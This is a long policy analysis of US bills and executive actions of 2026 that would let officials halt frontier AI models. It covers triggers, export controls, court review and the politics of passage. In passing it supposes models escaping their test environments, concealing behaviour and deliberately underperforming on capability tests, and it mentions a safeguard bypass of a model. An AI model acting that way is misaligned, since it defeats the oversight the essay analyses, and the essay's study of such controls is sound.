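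A harm trigger is the hardest kind to abuse, because an official has to point to deaths or damage that others can check. But it allows a halt only after the harm has happened, which in the worst cases is too late. Damage can also be a poor measure of how dangerous a model is, because it depends heavily on the victim. The same break-in might cost $20 million at a firm with good backups and $150 million at a firm without them. Only the second would pass the Kill Switch Act's $100 million threshold, although the model did the same thing both times. Early damage estimates are also unreliable, and a victim may not want to publish one.

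Lawmakers can avoid some of this delay by using dangerous behaviour as the trigger, even if it causes no harm. The Kill Switch Act does this by counting loss of control and concealment as incidents. The FRONTIER Act requires a report, but not a halt, after similar events. A behaviour trigger risks overreaction, because models often do small things nobody intended, and a statute can't easily distinguish a harmless lapse from the first sign of something worse.

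The more often small escapes lead to large ones, the more overreaction is worth accepting. Suppose every escape led to a two-week pause that cost $20 million and was long enough to fix the problem, and that one escape in 50 would otherwise have led to a $5 billion disaster. Fifty pauses would cost $1 billion and prevent $5 billion in damage. If only one escape in 500 would have led to a disaster, the pauses would cost $10 billion, twice the damage they prevented. There have been too few public incidents to estimate the true rate.

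A capability trigger can work before anything goes wrong. S. 5616 has one that compares a model's help with weapons to a baseline, and the 2024 act has one that moves a model into a higher tier based on a benchmark score. The usual error is to treat models with the same abilities as equally dangerous. If two models are equally good at hacking but only one leaves its test environment, a test of hacking skill alone would either restrict both or clear both. It could also miss a model that deliberately did badly. For automated research, though, a capability trigger is probably indispensable, because there may be no harm or misbehaviour to observe until the successor model exists.

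Official judgement can take account of all this, including facts that the drafters never imagined. The FRONTIER Act's emergency power and the SAFE AI Act's power to block a release both rely heavily on it. But the outcome then depends on who holds the office. Given the report on the invented escape, one Commerce Secretary might see a small loss and a completed repair, while another might see a model that could do the same to 51 firms. Both could defend their reading of the FRONTIER Act, and the company could not have known in advance which one it would face. Critics worry mostly about an official who acts too readily. A Secretary could also be too timid without breaking any rule, because the bill permits an order but never requires one.

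For the invented case, the best trigger would combine observed behaviour with judgement. A confirmed escape would trigger a pause of a week or two, regardless of the damage, and an official would need a reasoned finding to extend it. The FRONTIER Act's provisional order comes fairly close, since the Secretary can issue one before completing the full finding. But it requires a preliminary determination of catastrophic risk, and in the first few days officials might know only that the model had escaped. An escape trigger would do nothing about automated research, which needs a standing limit like the one the SAFE AI Act would allow.

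## Who would decide, and what would restrain them

Even without these bills, the executive branch reviews some models before release and has an agreement with six large companies. In June 2026 it forced two models off the market under a law that Congress wrote for other purposes. Almost all of this is either voluntary or legally doubtful, so a new statute could take power away from officials as well as give it to them.

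### Reviews and promises without legal force

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the White House executive order of 2 June, set up the review of models before release. The director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests to decide which models are good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether its model qualifies and give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. The developer and the government can then choose those partners together.

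The order binds federal agencies but not developers, and the agencies had 60 days to set this up. Under one clause, the section on frontier models authorises no compulsory licensing, preclearance or permits. The tests cover only cyber capabilities, so a model that was excellent at designing pathogens but poor at hacking would not qualify.

On 29 September, after the summer's break-ins, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed an accord (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Under it, companies should monitor their models during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor to check it again, and have an independent board committee oversee the results. The accord creates no regulatory requirements, but Trump called it morally binding and said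 that AI firms should police themselves.

Five days later he announced the Super Intelligence (SI) Force, led by the Director of National Intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026). On 15 October the force adopted a charter that gives it until about 12 February 2027 to work out how the government should handle the technology. It has asked the President's science advisers to assess cyber risks, biological risks and the control of models (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*).

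Under pledges from a meeting between this force and the six companies, each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal safety team and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. But Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, notes that the pledges are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company that missed the December deadline would break no law, though the FTC might sue it for deceptive business practices if it falsely told customers it had an auditor.

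If an auditor found a serious danger in January, the report would go to the company's board committee, and the accord gives no official the power to stop the model.

### The export order

The Commerce Department stopped two models with an "is informed" letter to Anthropic dated 12 June. Such a letter requires one company to get a licence for a particular kind of export and takes effect without public rulemaking. Commerce had used these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) called the breadth of this one unprecedented. The letter covered foreign nationals anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

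Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Commerce Department's export bureau, told a House committee that no other agencies had reviewed the decision to impose export controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and that none needed to (S&P Global, 2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, after 18 days (Cyber Security News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026).

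The letter's legality depends on whether using a hosted model counts as an export. Under the export rules, a company that releases controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States has "exported" it to that person's home country. Handing over a model's weights would fit this rule well, but customers of a hosted model receive only its answers.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the Commerce Department's case strained. Commerce said in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules. The rules on deemed exports also exclude object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, even though an engineer can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it. Commerce could reply that foreign laboratories can distil a model by training their own on its answers, but the object-code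 rule suggests that such laborious extraction isn't enough to make access an export.

Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, is more sympathetic to the government and calls its authority "plausible". The export rules cover information necessary to develop controlled items, so an answer that helped someone build a cyberweapon might be controlled technology. This theory supports blocking dangerous answers better than it supports blocking every foreign user. He also points out that in January the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would hardly have been necessary if existing law already covered it.

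Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June, a week before Commerce withdrew it. Such challenges are difficult because the export statute exempts decisions made under it from normal court review under the Administrative Procedure Act, so a challenger has to argue that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution.

### What the other laws could stop

Commentators often mention three other sources of authority. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the President put military orders ahead of civilian ones. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 lets the President block dealings in which foreigners have an interest, after declaring an emergency over a foreign threat. The third source is a set of supply-chain rules, including a 2019 executive order on technology from foreign adversaries and procurement laws that keep untrusted suppliers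 out of government systems.

| Authority | What it could stop | What it could not stop |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Sending weights abroad; perhaps foreigners' use of a hosted model | Use or training by Americans in the United States |
| IEEPA | Dealings with foreign governments, firms or people | Purely domestic training or use |
| Defense Production Act | Indirectly, a training run whose chips the government needed for defence | A model, simply because it was dangerous |
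| Supply-chain order of 2019 | Purchases of a hosted model from a foreign adversary | An American company's model, or copies of published weights |
| Procurement laws | Use in sensitive government systems | Sales to the public |

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used the Defense Production Act to make developers report training runs above 10^26 operations and the results of their safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The episode suggests that the Act is more useful for collecting information than for halting models.

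The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) looks broader, and the Treasury already uses it to restrict some cloud services to Russia. But a 1988 amendment exempts "informational materials", and the Harvard Law Review notes that a model and its answers arguably qualify. The 2019 order suits Chinese models better than American ones because it was meant to control imports.

None of these laws clearly lets an official stop an American company's American staff from using a model on the company's own computers. That is the largest gap for anyone worried about automated AI research, and only a new statute can reliably fill it.

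### Adding a power and taking others away

The FRONTIER Act would fill this gap by covering development and internal use. Its exclusivity clause would also limit the executive by making section 8 the only route for federal action based on an imminent catastrophic risk, unless another law expressly referred to that section. Because the clause depends on the official's reason for acting, it would affect some existing powers more than others.

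The clause might not have blocked the June letter. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, described the flaw in Fable 5 as enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon". Anthropic said that its tester had found only minor vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find. If Commerce had acted because it feared an imminent attack with damage above $1 billion, the clause would have made its letter unenforceable. But the letter cited a different ground, a rule on military-intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China. Officials might be able to avoid the clause by citing a ground it doesn't cover, unless a judge examined their real reason for acting.

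The clause would also make it easier to halt a model over a smaller danger than a larger one. An official who feared a $2 billion attack would have to follow section 8, with its deadlines and hearing, while one who feared a $200 million attack could still send an export letter with neither. Congress could remove this incentive to avoid section 8 by applying the clause to any halt based on what a model might do, however large the expected damage.

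A President could not bypass the clause by using IEEPA for the same purpose. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills, and judges have since allowed presidents the least power when they act against a statute. Courts would probably uphold an order under the Defense Production Act that diverted a developer's chips to military work, because it would be based on military need. They would probably also uphold a procurement ban based on distrust of the supplier.

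Criminal investigations are a harder case. FBI agents who seized servers to stop a runaway model would be federal officers limiting its use because of an imminent danger, and the developer could argue that only the Commerce Secretary may do that. A court would probably reject the argument, but Congress could easily add an exception for search warrants. Congress would also have to reconcile the clause with the AI Kill Switch Act if it passed both, because a Homeland Security order issued partly to prevent a second catastrophe might otherwise be invalid.

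### Who would hold the power

No department has all the expertise it would need to use a halt power, so any holder would have to rely on expertise from the others. Khan (2026) notes in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that the government has classified intelligence, weapons experts and secure computers, but lacks access to the models, up-to-date testing methods and developers' specialists. Agencies also lack workable arrangements for sharing clearances and data.

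| Proposed holder | Where proposed | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce | S. 5616, FRONTIER Act, SAFE AI Act, MONITOR Act | CAISI already tests models | Also promotes American business |
| Energy | S. 2938 | Weapons laboratories and supercomputers | Less experience with commercial software |
| Homeland Security | AI Kill Switch Act | CISA's cybersecurity staff | Less experience of testing models |
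| New agency | 2024 model act | Can hire for this one task | Starts without staff or procedures |
| New Cabinet department | Sanders bill | Direct access to the President | Slow to build |
| Federal court | Anthropic's draft bill | Independent of the President | Depends on others for technical knowledge |

Bullock values Commerce's long experience with complicated rules but doubts Lutnick's interest in AI safety. The June draft of the Great American AI Act would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI and moved it out of NIST, which is not a regulator. The FRONTIER Act authorises no comparable sum. Even so, Commerce is probably the best choice for a power that Congress wants in place soon, if it can use the Energy Department's laboratories.

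The President can dismiss the Secretaries of Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security as freely as the head of Sanders's proposed department. From 1935 the Supreme Court let Congress protect the members of some commissions from dismissal without good cause, but in June 2026 the Court ended removal protections for agency officials. Congress could still create the "independent oversight body" that Blumenthal and Hawley proposed in 2023, but the President could dismiss its head for halting a friendly company's model or for refusing to halt a critic's.

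A federal judge, who would decide under Anthropic's draft, is now the only proposed decision-maker whom a President cannot dismiss. This is a better argument for the draft than most of its critics acknowledge. But while a judge can refuse an unjustified halt, they cannot order one that the Commerce Department never requests, so a President could still protect a favoured company by stopping the department from making a request.

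Senate confirmation gives lawmakers some say over who is appointed. The heads of the offices proposed in S. 5616 and the 2024 model act would need it. The FRONTIER Act's Under Secretary would not, but the emergency power in that bill would belong to the Commerce Secretary, who does need confirmation.

A statute also protects the office itself. A department can't abolish an office created by Congress with a memo, though the office can still lose its staff or its leader. The Cyber Safety Review Board lacked that protection because it existed under an executive order. In January 2025, after the board had existed for three years, the Department of Homeland Security dissolved it by memo in the middle of its inquiry into Chinese break-ins at American telephone companies. The SI Force has no statute behind it either.

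### How the checks compare

| Halt power | Company's first chance to object | Who must prove the case | When a judge can act | Whose agreement the official needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 export letter | After the letter | The company | At once, on narrow grounds | Nobody's |
| 2024 model act, emergency order | Unclear | Unclear | At once against the administrator; less easily against the President | The President's, after two months |
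| S. 5616 | Before release | The under secretary, who must find a risk | Presumably after a refusal | Nobody's |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Within 48 hours of the order | Unclear | If the company sues within 60 days | Nobody's |
| FRONTIER Act | Normally before the order | The Commerce Secretary | After a final order | Nobody's |
| Anthropic's draft bill | In court | The Commerce Department | Before the halt | A judge's |

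In the June episode, the FRONTIER Act's protections would have improved on the letter. If the Secretary had issued a provisional order under the Act on 12 June, Anthropic would normally have had a chance to fix the flaw first, or received a written explanation of why there was no time. The order would have stated the conditions for lifting it, and congressional committees would have had a copy by 15 June.

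The hearing might not have helped. If Anthropic had applied on 22 June, the last possible day, the Secretary could have waited until 22 July to decide, and the order would have lapsed by 27 July. The actual controls ended on 30 June. A halt of that length could begin and end without a hearing or any ordinary court review, and if the order lapsed, the Secretary would never have to publish it.

Under the text from the U.S. House of Representatives, a company that wants to argue that a final order is invalid must sue before the government enforces it. Suing does not suspend the order. The company can appeal within 30 days of the district court's judgment, and both courts must handle the case quickly.

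Congress would also get a report every six months, but it would have no vote on whether an order continues. To end an order, it would have to pass a law, which the President could veto. An automatic end date that only Congress could extend would be a much stronger check, because supporters of a halt would have to win a vote to continue it. Requiring such a vote is impractical in the first weeks of an emergency, but it would be reasonable after two renewals, when a FRONTIER Act order could already have lasted more than ten months.

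### Constitutional challenges

A company could argue that a halt restricts speech, takes its property, denies it due process or rests on power that Congress may not delegate. Precedent suggests that most halts would survive the speech and property arguments. The due process argument is more serious, especially for the FRONTIER Act's provisional orders.

The speech argument is strongest for published weights. In 2000 a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code, though the government could still regulate it. No such precedent covers weights, which people can't read as they read code. National security also matters greatly to judges. In January 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or have it banned in the United States, despite the law's effect on users' speech.

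A full shutdown may be easier to defend on this ground than a milder order that would cost the company far less. If the Secretary stopped a model only from answering questions about virology, the restriction would depend on the content of the answers, and courts examine such restrictions more strictly.

The Fifth Amendment does not usually require the government to pay for a temporary ban on using property. In 2002 the Supreme Court held that a 32-month halt to building around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking, and a 45-day order is much shorter. A claim would be stronger if officials seized chips or destroyed hardware, as the 2024 model act would apparently allow. S. 2938 would compel access to weights, and developers might also bring claims if the government disclosed those weights, since trade secrets can count as property.

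Due process normally requires notice and a hearing before the government takes away something valuable. In an emergency, a prompt hearing afterwards can be enough. The Supreme Court accepted this in 1981 for orders that immediately closed dangerous surface mines, under a statute that gave officials five days to answer a request for temporary relief. The FRONTIER Act gives the Secretary up to 30 days and bars ordinary court review until there is a final order. A company that lost its main product for 45 days could reasonably argue that this was not prompt. A shorter deadline would put little burden on the government, because the Secretary already needs some evidence to issue the order.

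The argument that Congress would be delegating too much of its power is weaker. Congress may let officials fill in details if it gives them an intelligible principle to follow. The Supreme Court has not struck down a federal law for breaking this rule since 1935, and it rejected another such challenge in 2025. The FRONTIER Act's thresholds of 50 casualties and $1 billion are much more precise than standards that courts have accepted. The SAFE AI Act's power to block models that seem unacceptably dangerous is vaguer but would probably survive a challenge too.

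A related doctrine is a bigger threat to powers improvised from existing law. The Supreme Court now expects clear authority from Congress before an agency makes decisions of great economic and political importance. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) described the June order as expanding export law to cover the mere use of AI models. A statute that names frontier models would remove most of that difficulty.

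### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A contract dispute is the most direct evidence of how officials might misuse a security power. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept restrictions, and in February 2026 the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk.

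Two courts reached conflicting results. In August a federal court in California found that a designation under one law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court voted 2–1 to uphold a parallel designation under a different law, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The ruling still stood in mid-November.

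The August ruling supports the fear that a President would use a halt power against critics, but it also shows that judges can recognise retaliation when officials call it security. The September ruling is less reassuring for companies, because it suggests that a court may accept a security judgement even after another court has found an improper motive behind a similar decision. The August decision came about six months after the designation, and a company could replace its best model in that time.

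Unlike a halt, the designation restricted only government business, and Anthropic went on training models and selling them to the public. Nobody had to find a danger of mass casualties, set an end date or hold the kind of hearing that the FRONTIER Act would require. It is therefore hard to predict from the rulings how judges would treat an order based on evidence that a model was about to cause a catastrophe.

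They also do not prove that the June export order was retaliation, though there were grounds for suspicion. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order, and Rozenshtein noted reports that officials had no plans to restrict other models with comparable abilities. But a business partner of Anthropic's had demonstrated a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and the Commerce Department lifted the controls within three weeks.

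The majority's reasoning could also create a problem for the AI Kill Switch Act. That bill would require companies to be able to shut their models down, including by cutting off particular customers. Such a switch would give a developer more influence over a model in military use, which is what the Pentagon objected to. Congress would need to decide who controls the switch for models that the armed forces depend on.

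The FRONTIER Act's limits on court review are most troubling in cases of retaliation. Before a final order, the bill preserves only claims that section 8, or the Secretary's structure or authority under the act, violates the Constitution. A company that accepted the law but believed the Secretary was punishing it for its opinions would be making a different claim, similar to the one that succeeded in California. A judge might hear it anyway, since courts are reluctant to read a statute as barring constitutional claims. Congress could settle the matter by preserving claims that a particular order is unconstitutional.

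## Why none of the proposals has become law

Most of the proposals never reached a vote in Congress. At least five were formally introduced, but no committee appears to have voted on any of them.

| Proposal | Furthest point reached | Fate by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Blumenthal-Hawley licensing framework | Published September 2023 | Never became a bill; its sponsors turned to testing |
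| Center for AI Policy's two model acts | Published April 2024 and April 2025 | No sponsor |
| S. 5616 (Romney group) | Introduced 19 December 2024; Senate Commerce Committee | Lapsed 3 January 2025 |
| S. 2938 (AI Risk Evaluation Act) | Introduced 29 September 2025; Senate Commerce Committee | No recorded action |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Introduced 23 July 2026; House Homeland Security Committee | Pending |
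| FRONTIER Act | Introduced 23 July 2026; two House committees | Pending; Trahan has published a revision |
| Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar draft | Circulated September 2026 | Apparently never introduced |
| Sanders's ban on superintelligence | Unveiled 23 September 2026 | No reported vote |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Circulated autumn 2026 | No known sponsor; the company promised changes |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft, 2 December 2026 | Not yet introduced |
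| MONITOR Act | Introduced 3 December 2026 | Pending |

All the pending bills will lapse on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes them first.

### What the committees approved instead

Congress did work on AI bills during this period. Saxena counted 11 that cleared House committees in summer 2026. Ten of these are probably the package that the House Science Committee approved on 25 June. In its summary, the committee describes the bills in that package as covering research computing, education, data standards and voluntary guidelines. It does not describe any of them as giving anyone the power to stop a model.

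The eleventh bill is harder to identify. The summary of Saxena's article mentions a measure on transparency, incident reporting and outside audits, but that measure was probably not one of the 11. The description fits the FRONTIER Act, and LegiScan still listed no committee action on that bill in September.

The most relevant bill in the Science Committee's package is the AI Security and Innovation Act, which passed 29–0. It would give CAISI a statutory basis and direct it to measure the risks of frontier models, according to Valerie Foushee's office (*Rep. Foushee-led Generative AI Labeling, Frontier AI Safety, and Data Center Measures*, 2026). The committee added an amendment telling CAISI to study trends in autonomous AI research. Obernolte offered another to raise the centre's authorised funding to $100 million, then withdrew it. The bill would be useful groundwork for a halt power, which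 would need testers like CAISI, but it doesn't compel developers to do anything.

Even uncontroversial AI bills tend to stall after the committee vote. The Senate Commerce Committee approved ten on 31 July 2024, but the law firm Mintz thought them unlikely to pass because so little time remained (*Senate Commerce Committee Advances 10 AI Bills*, 2024). That September, the House Science Committee approved nine more by voice vote. DLA Piper (2024) said the main threat to them was lack of time, not controversy. One of the nine, the CREATE AI Act, was back before the same committee in June 2026.

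### State laws as the price of a deal

A main reason Republican leaders wanted any federal AI law was to override state laws, which is known as preemption. In November 2025 President Trump demanded "one Federal Standard" in place of 50 state regimes (Jung, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, 2026). On 20 March 2026 the White House published a legislative framework that included preemption. The Speaker, the majority leader and three committee chairs promised the same day to act on it (House Judiciary Committee, *House Will Work to Implement National AI Framework*, 2026). One of the chairs was Brett Guthrie, whose Energy and Commerce Committee later received the FRONTIER Act.

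Attempts to preempt state AI laws had already failed twice. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on those laws from a budget bill. The second attempt came later that year, when House Republican leaders considered putting preemption into the annual defence bill. Public Citizen attacked this in *House GOP Attempts to Slip AI Preemption Into the NDAA* as an attempt to smuggle it through. Jung concluded that Republicans would need a bipartisan compromise. The June 2026 draft of the Great American AI Act attempted one by offering Democrats binding rules for developers and Republicans a three-year freeze on state regulation of AI development.

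Many Democrats rejected the offer. Ted Lieu, who co-chairs the House Democratic Commission on AI, said the draft was "not something that would work" and criticised its drafters for not building consensus first, according to the legislative news service Legis1. ARI ran advertisements against preemption in Trahan's home state. On 17 June a coalition of Massachusetts groups, including Common Cause and local chapters of the progressive network Indivisible, asked her to reconsider, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026).

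Republicans objected as well as Democrats. On 16 June, 203 state legislators, 98 of them Republicans, wrote to Congress demanding that it drop the preemption clause. Trahan replied that states would keep control over how people use AI, including over discrimination, deception and consumer harm. Roll Call reported that her office described the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois as "federalized", a term the draft did not distinguish from "preempted".

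None of those state laws contains a halt power. CSIS found that the shutdown requirement in California's SB 1047 had been one of its most controversial clauses, and that the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan and New York all left it out. The dispute over whether federal law should preempt these state laws therefore delayed federal bills that did contain a halt power. Carson responds that preemption would turn the present minimum into a maximum, so states could not go further later.

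It is less certain how far the industry also made preemption a condition for accepting a halt power. Companies plainly want one set of rules, and Anthropic's draft bill paired a weak halt power with limits on the states. But the bill was one company's proposal, and it does not show that the industry as a whole would have accepted a strong halt power in exchange for preemption.

### A White House that prefers its own powers

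The President's opposition is the best-documented obstacle. The administration spent 2025 removing what it considered barriers to AI development. According to CSIS, its approach changed in April 2026, when Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos model because the model was so good at finding software flaws. Kevin Hassett, the President's chief economic adviser, then spoke publicly of an order that would allow models to be released only "after they've been proven safe", which would have been close to licensing. The order Trump signed in June made the reviews voluntary.

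Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to force two models off the market. The administration had evidently become more willing to intervene but no more willing to ask Congress for a law. On 14 September Trump called the danger a hoax. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) quotes him as writing that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies". He said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

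The President's position may be partly self-interested, since the FRONTIER Act's exclusivity clause would restrict his freedom to act. No public statement shows that the clause influenced him. Two weeks later, he signed an accord with six companies that again relied on promises.

House Speaker Mike Johnson took the same position. He said companies could regulate themselves and slow down if they wished, but a moratorium would make the United States lose its lead over China. Johnson controls which bills reach the House floor, so his opposition was itself an obstacle. Republican senators were less united. Thom Tillis of North Carolina, who was retiring, rejected the word "hoax" but wanted the industry to work out its own rules before Congress wrote some of them into law. Hawley wanted to make the administration's informal testing more formal.

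### Committees, campaign money and the calendar

No single House committee is responsible for AI. A bill sent to two committees, as the FRONTIER Act was, normally advances only if both chairs support it or the Speaker intervenes.

In February 2025 Obernolte was pressing for a select committee on AI. He told Axios (2025) that existing committees were resisting because they felt "we want to steal their jurisdiction away". Lieu has also privately proposed a select committee to Democratic leaders, according to Solender. Committees do compete over jurisdiction, but there is no public evidence that a chair blocked a halt power for that reason. A simpler explanation is that the chairs were following the Speaker and the White House.

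The evidence on campaign money is also mixed. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a group that can spend unlimited sums on elections but cannot give to candidates. Its funders include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Its Republican branch spent $259,682 supporting Obernolte, according to the Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group. Yet seven weeks after his June primary, Obernolte introduced a bill that would let the Commerce Secretary suspend AI models, including OpenAI's. Campaign money may still have shaped the bill's details or kept other members quiet, and either effect would be hard to detect.

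The congressional calendar was a more visible obstacle. The House planned to leave in September for a six-week recess that would last until after the election, and Johnson signalled that it would not act on AI before then. In the Senate, the Republican whip, John Barrasso, said he did not see a solution that was "going to have a vote", and pointed to other priorities. Thune was unsure whether his draft with Klobuchar would gain support, although it started from a stronger position than most because it built on a bill the two senators had got through committee in the previous Congress.

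A shortage of time is only part of the explanation, because House leaders found floor time for a bill on data centres when both parties agreed and the President did not object. In July the Energy and Commerce Committee voted 52–0 for a bill to protect electricity customers from the cost of data centres, according to Broadband Breakfast's *House Committee Approves Package to Address Data Centers’ Growing Energy Demands* (2026). On 16 September the full House passed a bill on the same subject, the Associated Press reported.

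### What the summer changed

The break-ins of July to September made legislation more urgent, but they cannot explain all the changes in the text. The emergency power first appeared in the July version of the FRONTIER Act, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. The file name of the section-by-section summary from Lori Trahan's office (2026) includes the date 21 July, the day of the disclosure, so the sponsors had probably settled the text before then. The June export controls, which both supporters and critics considered improvised, are a more likely influence on the emergency power.

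Public support for federal action grew in September. Early that month a researcher resigned from Anthropic, warning that people building AI believed it could kill everyone within the decade. Other current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI also spoke out. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, then said the company wanted Congress to act before it adjourned, and called for "meaningful action over policy perfection" (quoted in Gold). On 16 September Trahan and Beyer led a bipartisan appeal to House leaders to act at once (*Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*, Lori Trahan's office, 2026). Common Cause, whose Massachusetts branch had opposed Trahan's draft in June, signed the ARI letter the same day. The signatories accepted a federal law as long as states could go further.

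The warnings and the break-ins came so close together that it is unclear which influenced members of Congress more, but neither led to a vote. Some of the proposals made in response were also much milder than a halt power. According to Whitesides's office, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act is a response to the July letter from AI company employees and would have CAISI track how much AI research models can do on their own.

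By December the leading bills were stronger than those of the summer, but had fewer Republican sponsors.

| Proposal | Power to halt a model | Effect on state laws | Republican sponsors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act, June draft | Apparently none | Overrides laws on model development for three years | 3 |
| FRONTIER Act, July | Emergency orders | Overrides new duties on disclosure, auditing and incident reports | 3 |
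| SAFE AI Act, December | Testing bar, emergency orders, limits on growth | Leaves stronger laws in place | 1 |
| MONITOR Act, December | Approval before release | Leaves stronger laws in place | None |
| FRONTIER Act, Trahan's revision | Power to block dangerous models | Leaves stronger laws in place | None |

The most likely reason is that Democrats no longer needed to offer preemption after winning the election, though this is an inference from the timing. Neither Trahan nor Obernolte has publicly explained why he is missing from the revision, and he may object to the wider halt power as much as to the change on state laws.

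### What voters say

Polls generally show support for slower AI development, but the results depend heavily on the wording. In spring 2025 Gallup surveyed 3,128 adults for the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that wants the United States to stay ahead in AI. Asked to choose, 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% preferred the fastest possible development with fewer rules. This is good evidence that people will accept some delay, particularly given the sponsor's interests. But the poll did not test whether they would let an official switch off a model they use, and the mention of "data security" may have attracted people who were not thinking of catastrophes.

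The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence, surveyed 2,000 adults that autumn. It found that 64% thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. The figure combines supporters of a conditional ban with supporters of a permanent one, so it doesn't measure support for Sanders's bill. Both surveys predate the incidents of 2026. Hashim and colleagues report that a newer poll by the publication Transformer found that voters want the next president to back a slowdown, but they don't give the poll's sample or wording.

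People may want a slowdown without voting on the issue. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, judged that AI did not decide people's votes in November, except in some local races and ballot measures. More than 30 measures to restrict data centres passed. Those results are firmer evidence than a poll, but unlike a model in a laboratory, a new data centre affects its neighbours' electricity bills and land.

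### What the elections change

Democrats won both houses on 3 November and take control in January 2027. They will then choose the committee chairs and decide which bills reach the floor, so Johnson and Barrasso will no longer be an obstacle. A bill will still need 60 votes to end debate in the Senate, and the President can still veto it. *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI* (Revell, 2026) also stresses these two obstacles.

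The morning after the election, Hashim thought Democrats might end up with 56 Senate seats and as many as 261 in the House. On those figures, and with every Democrat in favour and every member voting:

- ending debate in the Senate would take 4 Republican votes (60 − 56);
- overriding a veto in the Senate would take 11 (67 − 56);
- overriding a veto in the House would take 29 (290 − 261).

The SAFE AI Act has one Republican sponsor, Representative Celeste Maloy. Finding four Republican senators to support a halt power seems achievable, since Hawley alone has sponsored two proposals on frontier AI. Congress seems unable to override a veto unless many Republicans break with Trump, so in practice a halt power probably needs his signature.

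Hashim thinks the election made that signature more likely but not certain. He predicted that a bill stronger than the July FRONTIER Act would pass in the first few months of 2027, with tough standards and compulsory approval for the most powerful models. He reasoned that Trump hates losing and may replace the advisers who misjudged the election, and that companies will soften their opposition because they expect a Democratic president in 2028. Members of Congress also have less to fear from the industry's campaign groups, since Leading the Future lost the only competitive race it entered, in South Carolina, while groups that favour AI safety did well.

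The point about campaign groups is based on election results, though one lost race is weak evidence. The other points are guesses about what Trump and the companies will do, and Trump's public statements on new AI laws are evidence against the guess about him. Democrats could instead attach a halt power to a spending or defence bill that the President needs, much as House Republicans tried to do with preemption. Franzen (2026) notes in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* that Democrats will have more power in spending negotiations.

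They would first have to agree on which kind of halt power to attach. In June Axios predicted that a Democratic House would use the party's own framework instead of Trahan's bipartisan deal. That prediction has partly come true, but Trahan rewrote the deal herself.

Republican support may still depend heavily on Obernolte. Since April 2026 he has led the Republican Policy Committee, which helps set the party's legislative priorities in the House, so his name on a bill could bring more votes than Maloy's. Trahan is still talking to him. If he asks for preemption in return for his support, Democrats will have to decide whether a federal halt power is worth a concession that many of them rejected in June.
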